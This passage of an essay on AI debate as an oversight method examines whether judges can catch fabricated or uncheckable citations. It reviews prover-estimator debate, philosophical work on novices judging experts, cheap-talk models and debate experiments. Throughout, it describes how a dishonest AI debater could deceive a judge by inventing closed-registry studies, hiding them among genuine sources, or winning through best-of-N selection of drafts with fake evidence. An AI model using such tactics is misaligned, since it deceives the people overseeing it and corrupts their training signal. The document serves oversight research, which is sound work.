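The sources also need to be independent. If 200 papers analysed the same closed registry, they would all be worthless if the registry were fake. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) ask whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. This is a serious worry for medical citations, since dozens of papers can draw on one data set without making that obvious.

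Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. So the argument has to be fairly short, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either sort of argument. The claim about the 200 medicines may be an example, because it is false if even one combination is dangerous.

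Better debate rules can't fully remove this limit. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of checks a judge needs, even with help from an honest critic. Suppose an argument holds only if all 200 studies it cites are genuine, and a single false one could be anywhere among them. By their formula, a judge who wants to be right at least 90% of the time, whether or not there is a false study, needs at least 160 checks.

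However, this assumes that the critic knows only what the checks reveal about the studies. A critic who recognises the false study can name it, as the all-powerful debaters in *Debate is efficient with your time* always can, and the judge then needs only one check.

### Finding a false source and proving it false

To defeat a false citation, an honest debater has to find the false source and show the judge that it is false.

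| Case | Can the honest debater locate the false source? | Can it show the judge that the source is false? |
|---|---|---|
| One invented study in a closed registry | Usually, because there is only one to suspect | Usually not |
| 200 published studies, two of them misreported | No | Yes, once it has found one |
| 200 studies of closed registries, two of them invented | No | No |

More checking helps with the published studies but not with the closed registries. An argument that needs only a majority of its sources to be genuine doesn't help with the registries either. Even if a quarter of them were fake, the judge could pick a fake one and be unable to tell.

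A dishonest debater could also mix sources that the judge can check with sources that the judge can't. Suppose the debater invents two closed registries and cites them alongside 198 genuine published studies. Every check the judge can complete will support the debater, and a judge who checks ten studies and finds them all genuine may trust the other 190 sources more than before.

A debater that deliberately invented two registries knows which two they are, whereas neither debater in the RSA-2048 argument knows a factor of the number. This difference might help. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if only one debater knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the opponent should be able to see that debater's thoughts or context, though this wouldn't be enough if one model were much stronger than the other.

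If the dishonest debater planned its fake sources in private notes, an opponent who could read those notes would find the fakes immediately and could probably convince the judge by quoting the notes. But a debater that misremembers a study and believes it is real leaves no such notes.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that an honest debater can beat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true.

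1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the main claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also give probabilities for combinations of them, such as "exactly two of these are false".
4. If Bob's new probabilities imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points from him. If they imply that it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points to him.
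5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the final subclaim is true. Alice gains or loses points depending on how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and in which direction.

The points at stake grow with each round. If Bob lies early and then switches to honest probabilities, he loses more in the later round than he gained by lying.

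Suppose Alice makes the false claim about the 200 medicines, and neither debater knows which two studies are false. Bob can defend the truth without accusing any particular study. He says that the claim is almost certainly false, that two of the studies are false, and that each study therefore has a 99% chance of being genuine. Alice has to pick a study and say that 99% is too low. If that study is genuine, Bob was wrong by one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. If it is false, she loses heavily. Because she can't do better than picking at random, her gains and losses cancel out on average.

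But Bob can give the same numbers when all 200 studies are genuine and Alice is telling the truth. She can then show only that he is off by one percentage point on each study, even though his conclusion is completely wrong. The honest prover's guarantee therefore requires an extra condition, called stability. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong. The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on small changes in the evidence.

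Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 for a claim that two-thirds of studies support. If Bob falsely denies that most studies found a benefit, he must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on some study, which Alice can pick. When the conclusion needs all 200 studies, ρ is 200, and Bob can avoid exposure by keeping his errors to half a percentage point per study.

When an argument isn't stable, Bob can still defeat false claims on average, but Alice may lose with a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer way to fail. They expect training to push Alice towards a stable argument if there is one. For the 200 medicines, she might look for several large studies of patients who take compound K with many other drugs. If no such studies exist, the protocol will reject her claim even if it is true.

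Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She pointed out that it excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also acknowledged that honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed and hoped to see more experiments with people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in their main theorem that came from their original definition of stability.

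The protocol also limits how many sources Alice can put forward at once. The theorem allows Bob an amount of computation that grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. With 200 subclaims, this would be far beyond any computer, so Alice would have to arrange her sources in small groups over several rounds. Each extra round increases the number of debates needed for a useful training signal.

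The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 covers the same class of arguments with simpler rules. If Bob shows that Alice's argument depends too heavily on small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of her subclaims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but not to know which subclaims are false. If ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer in each run, so about 150 runs give a 90% chance. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average.

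### Closed sources are still a problem

Both protocols help an honest debater who can't locate the false source, but they don't help the debater show that a source is false, since both still end with a human judging one small claim.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can give a citation to a closed registry a 95% chance of being genuine instead of calling it an invention. But as with Barnes and Christiano's scoring rule, someone has to find out which registries are real. If the judge believes every citation that includes a precise number, Bob will lose points in the last round for doubting any of them. His best strategy is to predict that the judge will believe them all, and the consistency checks then push him to accept the conclusion too. An audit after the debate could correct the judge's errors about published studies, but not about records that a hospital has destroyed.

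### A first test with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first complete experimental test of prover-estimator debate. They trained language models to debate multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct. Both the prover and the estimator began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, checking each final claim several times and deciding by majority vote.

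Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the stand-in judge's verdicts. They updated the estimator every round but the prover only every fifth round, so that the estimator could adapt to each version of the prover. Training lasted up to 100 rounds.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without steadily declining. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from that of the initial model. Larger versions, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, did not clearly improve either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

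Guan and Hou call these failures structural rather than a result of scale, and blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn through this kind of training. Their warning that a good theoretical equilibrium may be hard to reach in practice is fair, but their experiment doesn't establish it. The limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and poor-quality subclaims, any of which could explain the results. They also write in their abstract that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

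Guan and Hou also departed from the theory in one important way, by training their estimator only to match the stand-in judge. In the theory, the estimator gains whatever the prover loses.

The researchers say that their results don't refute prover-estimator debate, and that they didn't test obfuscated arguments because they never built debates with hidden flaws. They also didn't include sources that nobody could open. They suggest starting again with claims that a program can check reliably, such as whether a passage contains a certain quotation, and training the estimator on its own before it faces a prover. Anyone testing citations could similarly plant two false studies among 198 genuine ones, and so know which were false even if the debaters didn't.

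## What if both debaters cite sources nobody can check?

The honest debater in the compound K case may also have to rely on a source that the judge can't open. Suppose it cites a genuine study, based on closed hospital records, in which readmissions didn't change among 2,600 patients. The dishonest debater cites its invented registry study of 4,112 patients, and each calls the other's study a fabrication. With no other evidence, the judge has to choose between two sources it can't read.

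### What can the judge learn from a citation?

A source nobody can check can still be evidence if the side that is right finds sources more often than the side that is wrong. Suppose at first that debaters cite only genuine studies, and that the side that is right can find one 90% of the time. The side that is wrong can find one 30% of the time, since some genuine studies reach false conclusions. Suppose also that whether one side finds a source doesn't affect whether the other does.

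| What happens | Probability if A is right | Probability if B is right | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A cites a source | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% | 21 to 1 for A |
| Only B cites a source | 3% | 63% | 21 to 1 for B |
| Both cite a source | 27% | 27% | Even |
| Neither cites a source | 7% | 7% | Even |

A judge who started at 50-50 should be about 95% sure that A is right if only A cites a source, but should return to 50-50 if B cites one too. A judge who sides with the only debater to cite a source, and guesses when both or neither do, is right 80% of the time.

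Most of the 21 comes from B's silence. Debaters who are wrong have nothing to cite seven times as often as those who are right (70% against 10%), while debaters who are right cite a source only three times as often as those who are wrong (90% against 30%). A dishonest debater can therefore do a lot of damage just by citing something.

If dishonest debaters learn to invent sources, and so cite one in 90% of debates instead of 30%, the right side and the wrong side will each be the only one to cite a source in 9% of debates. A one-sided citation then no longer helps the judge, who is right half the time. If invented sources raise the 30% only to 60%, a one-sided citation is still six times as likely to come from the side that is right.

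Dishonest debaters can also invent too many sources. If they cited one every time, only honest debaters would admit to having none, and a judge who knew this would side with the debater who had no source. Against such a judge, dishonest debaters do best by citing sources 90% of the time, as honest debaters do. But a judge who didn't know these rates, and kept siding with the only debater to cite a source, would reward dishonest debaters for inventing one every time and would be right in only 45% of debates.

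Comparing the sizes of the two studies won't help either, since a fabricator can always claim a larger one. Courts have faced a similar problem with paid witnesses. *Trials & tribulations* quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 remark that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount".

### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. Under that assumption, judges should accept whatever both debaters agree on, and if they find compelling evidence of a lie, they should rule against the liar. Barnes and colleagues thought judges would find it much easier to look for such evidence than to weigh the overall strength of two cases.

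When both debaters cite studies the judge can't check, assuming that one debater is honest doesn't tell the judge which one. Suppose that 70% of studies like these are genuine, independently of each other. Then both are genuine 49% of the time, only the first debater's is genuine 21% of the time, only the second debater's is genuine 21%, and both are fake 9%. If one debater is honest, the studies can't both be fake. If that debater also knows that the other's study is fabricated, as it claims, they can't both be genuine. The two remaining possibilities are equally likely, so the judge is at 50-50.

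The judge could do better with outside knowledge of how often each type of study is genuine. If 90% of studies like the honest debater's were genuine, compared with 50% of studies like its opponent's, the same reasoning would give odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the honest debater. But a dishonest debater that learned these rates would invent the more trusted type of study.

Barnes and colleagues accept that the assumption may be false, since both debaters may lie, but they argue that the judge's behaviour in that case hardly matters. If judges prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, and debaters who play well never both lie. This is a good defence when judges can detect lies. In the compound K debate, however, the judge sides with the honest debater only half the time, which does not meet the argument's main condition.

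They worry about the early stages of training, before debaters play well. If judges reliably prefer only complete honesty to dishonesty, a debater that cuts its lies from five to one may win no more often than before, so training would not reward it for gradually becoming more honest. The rule about agreed claims could also fail at this stage, because two dishonest debaters might both accept a falsehood that neither has a reason to dispute.

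A reader of Barnes and colleagues' post is more hopeful, arguing that if many debates end when one debater catches the other in a lie, the more blatant liar will usually get caught first, so training will still favour the more honest of the two. The reader adds that this depends on how much judges reward debaters for being right about irrelevant points. It also depends on whether an opponent can expose the lies, and an opponent can't expose the invented registry.

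### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Philosophers have studied the judge's position as the problem of a novice who hears two experts disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether the novice can have good reasons to trust one over the other without becoming an expert. Much of what experts say is "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't tell whether it is true. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that might still help the novice decide whom to trust.

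| Evidence | How it can help with human experts | What a dishonest debater can do |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other can't | Produce a plausible answer to anything |
| Agreement from other experts | Experts who worked independently are less likely to share a mistake | Invent experts, or cite people who copied each other |
| Appraisals and credentials | Qualified people have tested the expert | Invent a degree, a prize or a favourable review |
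| Interests and biases | Only one expert may have a reason to mislead | Lie about who paid for a study |
| Track records | The expert's earlier claims turned out to be true | Invent a record of success |

Goldman distinguishes better arguments from better debating skills. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to everything the other says and never gets one in return. A novice can reasonably take this as a sign that the first expert knows more, even without being able to tell whether the rebuttals are true. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those too.

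Language models can produce a rebuttal to almost anything, so this sign is probably weaker in AI debate. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers the possibility that every argument, even a sound one, has a "pseudo-defeater", a mistaken objection that initially convinces the judge. Under Bowman's rule, judges should stay undecided even when one debater argues far better, which in effect means disregarding this kind of evidence.

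Agreement from other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with a ratio of probabilities. Suppose expert X has asserted a claim and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement makes the claim more probable only if

P(Y agrees | X asserts it, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts it, and it is false).

If a debater would produce a supporting quote 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the quote adds no evidence, and neither would a hundred more like it. Suppose the dishonest debater quotes three reviewers who praise the registry study. Reviewers who had examined the data critically would be less likely to praise a bad study than a good one, but the debater could invent reviewers to praise any study, and the judge can't tell whether these three examined the data or were made up.

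The debaters' own interests don't help the judge choose between them, since both gain equally from winning. The interests behind a study may be more useful. Goldman cites an analysis of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An unfavourable report funded by the drug's own maker would therefore be especially convincing, so a debater has a reason to claim falsely that the maker of compound K funded such a study. The judge needs to confirm the funding outside the debate.

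Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Almost nobody could check it when he was writing, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right has good reason to think that person has real expertise. He admits that a juror can't leave the trial to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

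A developer who trains debaters is better placed than the juror to judge these citations, because the developer can record how each debater's citations fared in past audits. No debater can falsify that record by making a claim in a debate. But the two debaters are often copies of the same model, so they have the same record. A good record is also weak evidence about citations to closed registries, which the audits can't cover.

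A registry's track record may help the judge more than a debater's. If a closed registry has released figures on ten other drugs, and trials the judge can read have since confirmed nine of them, the judge has good reason to trust its next figure. But the judge also has to know that the figure cited in the debate came from the registry. Otherwise, the dishonest debater can attribute an invented result to a registry with an excellent reputation.

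### Is the judge's choice arbitrary?

Brewer makes a more pessimistic argument in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and about twelve non-mathematicians who hear both sides and decide. This would be a strange way to find the truth, but he thinks courts do something disturbingly similar whenever scientific witnesses contradict each other. According to *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, Judge Learned Hand had the same doubt in 1901, pointing out that trials need experts in the first place because jurors can't judge such matters.

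Brewer argues as follows:

1. To choose between scientific experts for a good reason, a person has to understand the aims and methods of science.
2. Most judges and jurors don't, so they rely on credentials, reputation and demeanour, which is how a witness looks and sounds.
3. Choices made that way are "epistemically arbitrary", which means that they rest on no adequate reason to think one expert is right.
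4. Verdicts that depend heavily on such choices are therefore often unjustified in law as well, because people are entitled to a decision that isn't arbitrary. Brewer calls this entitlement "intellectual due process".

One reply draws on Goldman's view that a novice can lack an expert's reasons and still have good reasons to think the expert has some. Suppose that when only one of two opposing witnesses has a doctorate in the subject, that witness is right 70% of the time. A juror who always sides with the witness who has the doctorate will also be right 70% of the time. The juror can do this without understanding the testimony, and it is much more accurate than tossing a coin, so "arbitrary" seems too strong. The reply works because witnesses can't award themselves doctorates. If they could print their own diplomas, and jurors couldn't check with the university, jurors would soon learn as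 little from a doctorate as the judge learned from the citations in the earlier calculation.

Goldman repeats Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay well for an impressive manner, as they do in adversarial legal systems. Training by debate creates a similar incentive, because it rewards whatever manner wins over the judge.

Another reply is to teach judges enough science that the first step of Brewer's argument no longer applies to them. The US Supreme Court has told federal judges to evaluate the validity of scientific evidence, and *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process* (Beecher-Monas, 2000) is a primer for judges on such evidence. Better training would help the judge in the compound K case spot weaknesses in the registry study's design, but not find out whether its patients existed.

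*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, but is also sceptical of his alternative, which is to judge the experts' reliability. Goldman's conclusion is modest, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom", and he allows that novices are often in a daunting position. His more hopeful examples rely on facts that novices can eventually check, like the eclipse. A judge who knows only what two debaters say has no such facts, so Brewer's pessimism seems right in that case.

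### A model in which debaters can't lie

A mathematical model of debate can give an encouraging result by leaving out false citations. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the world as a list of "features", each with a numerical value. Debaters take turns revealing features, and the judge updates its beliefs after each one. If the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, both debaters do best by giving the right answer, because either can reveal everything relevant. But if the answer depends on even one more feature, the debate can end with the worst possible answer.

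Kovařík and Carey's model assumes that debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could then test that feature and punish the liar. The judge can verify any feature, but only one per debate. This simplification is reasonable for the pixels of a photograph, but it doesn't fit the compound K debate, because the judge there can't test the one feature that matters.

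Kovařík and Carey study the case where each piece of evidence is independent of the others, so the judge can add up their weights or, equivalently, multiply the odds. Suppose each debater has three turns. The honest debater has three genuine studies, each of which multiplies the odds in its favour by 3, for a total of 27 to 1. The dishonest debater has one genuine but misleading study, also worth 3, and no other useful evidence. The judge ends at 9 to 1 for the right answer.

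If the dishonest debater can invent two more studies of the same strength, the two sides' evidence cancels out. If the invented studies are impressive enough to count 10 to 1 each, the dishonest debater's evidence comes to 300 to 1 against the honest debater's 27 to 1, and the judge favors the wrong answer by about 11 to 1. Combining the evidence correctly doesn't protect the judge, because the mistake is in the weight it gives each study.

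Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order in which debaters speak greatly changes their rewards, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. With independent, genuine evidence, the order doesn't affect the result, because each debater shows its strongest evidence. A developer could therefore run the compound K debate in both orders. If whoever cited last usually won, the debaters might be inventing studies to outdo each other. A result that stayed the same would prove little, because a debater might invent its most convincing study from the start.

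### Two biased advisers

Economists have also studied advisers whose statements nobody can verify. They call such statements "cheap talk", because a lie is as easy to tell as the truth. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts, one after the other. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction. It always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but the decision-maker still doesn't learn everything the experts know. Full disclosure becomes possible if the experts then get a chance to rebut each other.

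This result may not carry over to debate, because the experts in the model care about the truth. For example, the maker of compound K might want doctors to prescribe 10 milligrams more than the best dose, and an insurer might want 10 milligrams less. But both want a patient who needs more of the drug to get more, and the decision-maker can use this common interest to get information from them.

Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows that a decision-maker can learn the whole truth even from advisers with very large biases, provided the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a doctor has to choose both a dose and a length of treatment. The drug company wants too high a dose but has no bias about the length, while the insurer wants too short a treatment but has no bias about the dose. The doctor can ask the company about the length and the insurer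 about the dose. This works only if the advisers' biases point in different but not exactly opposite directions. If they are exactly opposed, there is no separate question on which the doctor can trust each adviser.

In a zero-sum debate about the drug compound K, one debater tries to maximize the probability that the judge decides the drug works, and the other tries to minimize it. Their goals are the same whether or not the drug works. If both can also say anything in either case, they are playing the same game in both. The minimax theorem, a basic result about zero-sum games, then implies that if both debaters play as well as they can, the judge is as likely to decide that the drug works when it doesn't as when it does.

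The earlier calculation about two worlds had to assume that the debaters used the same words in both. This argument assumes only that the debaters are skilled and that both can make the same claims equally easily. Later audits could give the debaters different incentives in the two cases, but not if the registry's records stay closed permanently.

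## What have experiments with AI debaters and judges found?

In experiments, debate has often helped judges find the right answer, but nearly always when the judge had some reliable evidence. In the best-known experiments, debaters argue about a story the judge can't read, and software checks that the passages they quote appear in it. In the newest, they argue about code, logic and mathematics, where a judge can test a claim by working through it. Neither setting is much like a debate that depends on a closed registry, but a few smaller tests suggest what happens when the judge has no reliable evidence.

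### Debates about a hidden story

Several teams have used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fiction is useful because judges can't already know the answer. A judge who hasn't read the story is a little like one who can't read a cited study, except that the researchers decide how much of the story the judge sees.

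The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question about a story, and to pick up to three short extracts as evidence. The 194 judges had only 90 seconds with the story, but they could click on an extract to jump to its place in the text and easily check it in context. The extracts made judges more accurate, but the arguments didn't help, and judges did best when they saw the extracts alone.

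One possible reason was that the two arguments didn't respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw only the story and the extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Judges who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that debate helped.

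In one of their examples, a writer used a genuine quotation to defend a false claim. The question was about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a real line in which the ship worries about displeasing its masters, and argued that masters who want unharmed captives are probably bounty hunters. The opponent replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge with the story could search it to confirm this, but one who saw only the quotations would have to take the opponent's word.

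In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges never saw the story being debated, only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted. The system highlighted genuine quotations so that judges knew they were word for word. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and the researchers also tried GPT-4 as a debater. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer.

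*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. Its debates included the software that labels quotations verified or unverified. It also tested judges who saw only the question and the two answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a model to win debates against copies of itself.

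| Experiment | Judge sees only the question | Judge hears one adviser | Judge hears a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | – | 80% | 78% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
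| *Training Language Models to Win Debates*, easier questions | – | 73.5% | 82.5% |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates*, harder questions | – | 56.7% | 65.7% |

Debate did better in every case except with the GPT-4 debaters of 2023, which quoted little and often repeated themselves. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

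*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned which side the adviser argued for.

### Where the improvement comes from

A dishonest adviser can quote only the passages that help their case. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time. When judges went wrong after hearing one adviser, the most common reason (52% of cases) was that they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest one. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. This is good evidence that debate helps against selective quotation, which software can't catch by matching quotes to the source.

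Honest debaters often failed to use the evidence available to them. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't presented important evidence from the story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, the honest debater chose quotations poorly in 67% of such debates. Both teams see this as a reason for optimism, since better debaters should make fewer of these mistakes. However, if an opponent cites a study that doesn't exist, even a better debater can't quote from it to refute the claim.

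Debaters also quoted slightly less than single advisers did to support their claims. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges trust a claim more when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. This is reasonable when the opponent has the whole story and could quote the line that contradicts the claim. But if the claim comes from an invented registry study, the opponent may fail to refute it because there is nothing to quote. A judge who applied the same habit there would trust invented studies more because an opponent was present.

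Most of the improvement over a single adviser seems to come from seeing evidence for both answers, and it is less clear how much comes from one debater exposing the other's mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compares debate with double consultancy, in which the judge hears an adviser for each answer but the advisers don't respond to each other. On the easier questions, judges were right 82.2% of the time with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On the harder questions, the figures were 62.0% and 65.7%. Judges were also just as accurate after one round of debate as after two.

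*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* reports similar results from some early tests. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as with ordinary exam questions, it was usually less accurate after a debate than when answering alone. Debate helped when the debaters could give the judge reliable information it lacked.

Replies may matter more with human judges. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, the judges in a study by Michael and colleagues had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. A false citation usually goes unchallenged in the opening statements, so an opponent needs at least one later turn to dispute it.

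These experiments also offer some support for letting judges stay undecided, as Bowman proposes. The human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* gave a confidence level with each verdict. Ignoring verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges answered 94% of those correctly. But judges can be overconfident. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

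### What happens without verified quotes?

The closest thing to a test of false citations is a side experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The researchers ran the debates in three versions:

1. The debaters could present only quotations from the story.
2. The debaters could make arguments but couldn't quote.
3. The debaters could do both, as in the main experiment.

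The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was least accurate when it saw only arguments. According to the researchers, a debater defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when the judge sees no quotations. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, so adding arguments helped the dishonest side. Parrish and colleagues likewise found that human judges did best with extracts and no arguments.

The comparison shows that much of the benefit came from the reliable quotations. However, it doesn't show what would happen if debaters could use unverified ones. A judge who sees no quotations may treat everything as one side's opinion, whereas an invented quotation looks like evidence.

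In another test, the researchers took finished debates and relabelled genuine quotations from either the honest or the dishonest debater as unverified. With the first set of instructions, this made no difference, because the judge believed unverified quotations just as much as verified ones. The researchers then explained the labels more fully and told the judge to pay attention to them. With these instructions, the judge was usually right when the dishonest debater's quotations were labelled unverified, and usually wrong when the honest debater's were.

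The judge had learned to follow the labels, which is useful only when the labels are right. If the honest debater in the compound K case quoted a real study that was missing from the software's library, the strict judge would probably side with the opponent.

The researchers also report that model judges sometimes gave weight to unverified quotations even when instructed not to trust them.

In the main experiment, judges also became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. The researchers made debaters more persuasive with a method called best-of-N, which generates several versions of an argument and keeps the one that a stand-in for the judge rates highest. This is encouraging because it suggests that training debaters to win could also help judges reach the right answer, though the result may depend on verification.

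In that experiment, the software labelled the quotations before the stand-in judge chose between versions. A version with a made-up quotation was therefore at a disadvantage, and debaters who selected from more versions ended up using more verified quotations. Without labels, the same method could have the opposite effect. Suppose that 10% of a debater's drafts contain an invented study, and that the judge always prefers those drafts. If the debater keeps the best of 16, the probability that it presents an invented study is

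1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%.

This could happen without any intent to deceive.

The researchers say their results hold only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, because otherwise the dishonest debater "could simply create an alternative narrative in which their answer is correct". They expect useful forms of debate to rely on trusted sources or data, and leave open how well the method would work if debaters had to quote from a large scientific literature.

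### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

Rahman and colleagues used questions closer to those on which people normally cite sources. Their debaters drew on reference sources to argue about disputed factual claims on COVID-19 and climate change, such as the one about cloth and surgical masks. The judges were people who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about the subject. Each judge heard either two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or a single adviser.

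Debate made judges more accurate than a single adviser did, by 4% to 10% across the two subjects. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained the most, up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges who started with the wrong view also moved towards the right one, with a gain of 4.7%.

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with models. Models told to play a person with particular beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for models without such a role and 70.1% for the human judges.

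These results are encouraging because the claims are real and many of the judges began with strong opinions. But judges of familiar claims can draw on background knowledge as well as the transcript, while the judge in the compound K case has no such knowledge. Someone who has followed the news about masks for years can notice that a supposed finding doesn't fit with anything they have read. This might be one reason the judges with mainstream beliefs gained more.

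The study shows that two advisers who argue from sources can help a person more than one adviser can. It didn't compare genuine citations with invented ones, so it doesn't show whether an opponent would expose an adviser who made up a source.

### Code, logic and mathematics

Much of the work in 2026 has moved away from hidden texts. Researchers wanted to know whether debate could provide a good training reward, so they chose tasks on which they could check the answers themselves. On these tasks, a critic who finds a mistake can show it to the judge, because anyone can run a program on a test case or check a step in a calculation. Reasoning can't reveal what a closed registry contains, so these experiments provide little evidence about external claims. They do show how judges respond to critics and what debaters learn when they are rewarded only for the judge's approval.

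*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated June 2026) tested eight combinations of task and models. A strong model proposed a solution to a problem, another copy of that model decided whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

The critic made judges clearly more accurate in five of the eight combinations, by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points. Judges improved mainly by rejecting wrong solutions, because the critic could give them a definite reason to do so, such as a difficult test case for a program. Without a critic, judges tended to accept whatever argument they were given. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged solutions to logic puzzles with arguments only from Opus 4.6, it agreed every time, and it was right 60.8% of the time because that share of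 the solutions was correct.

The judges also relied heavily on the critic. In one pair of models from the Qwen family, the judge's recall (how often it recognised the right verdict) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check the solution themselves. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no clear benefit beyond the critic's opening statement.

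A judge that defers to a well-informed critic will do well as long as the critic is sincere. The critics here had no reason to be insincere, since they chose which side to take. One commenter objected that this isn't really adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed and said they also planned to test the zero-sum version. If critics had to attack every source, a judge that deferred to them this much would reject genuine studies along with invented ones.

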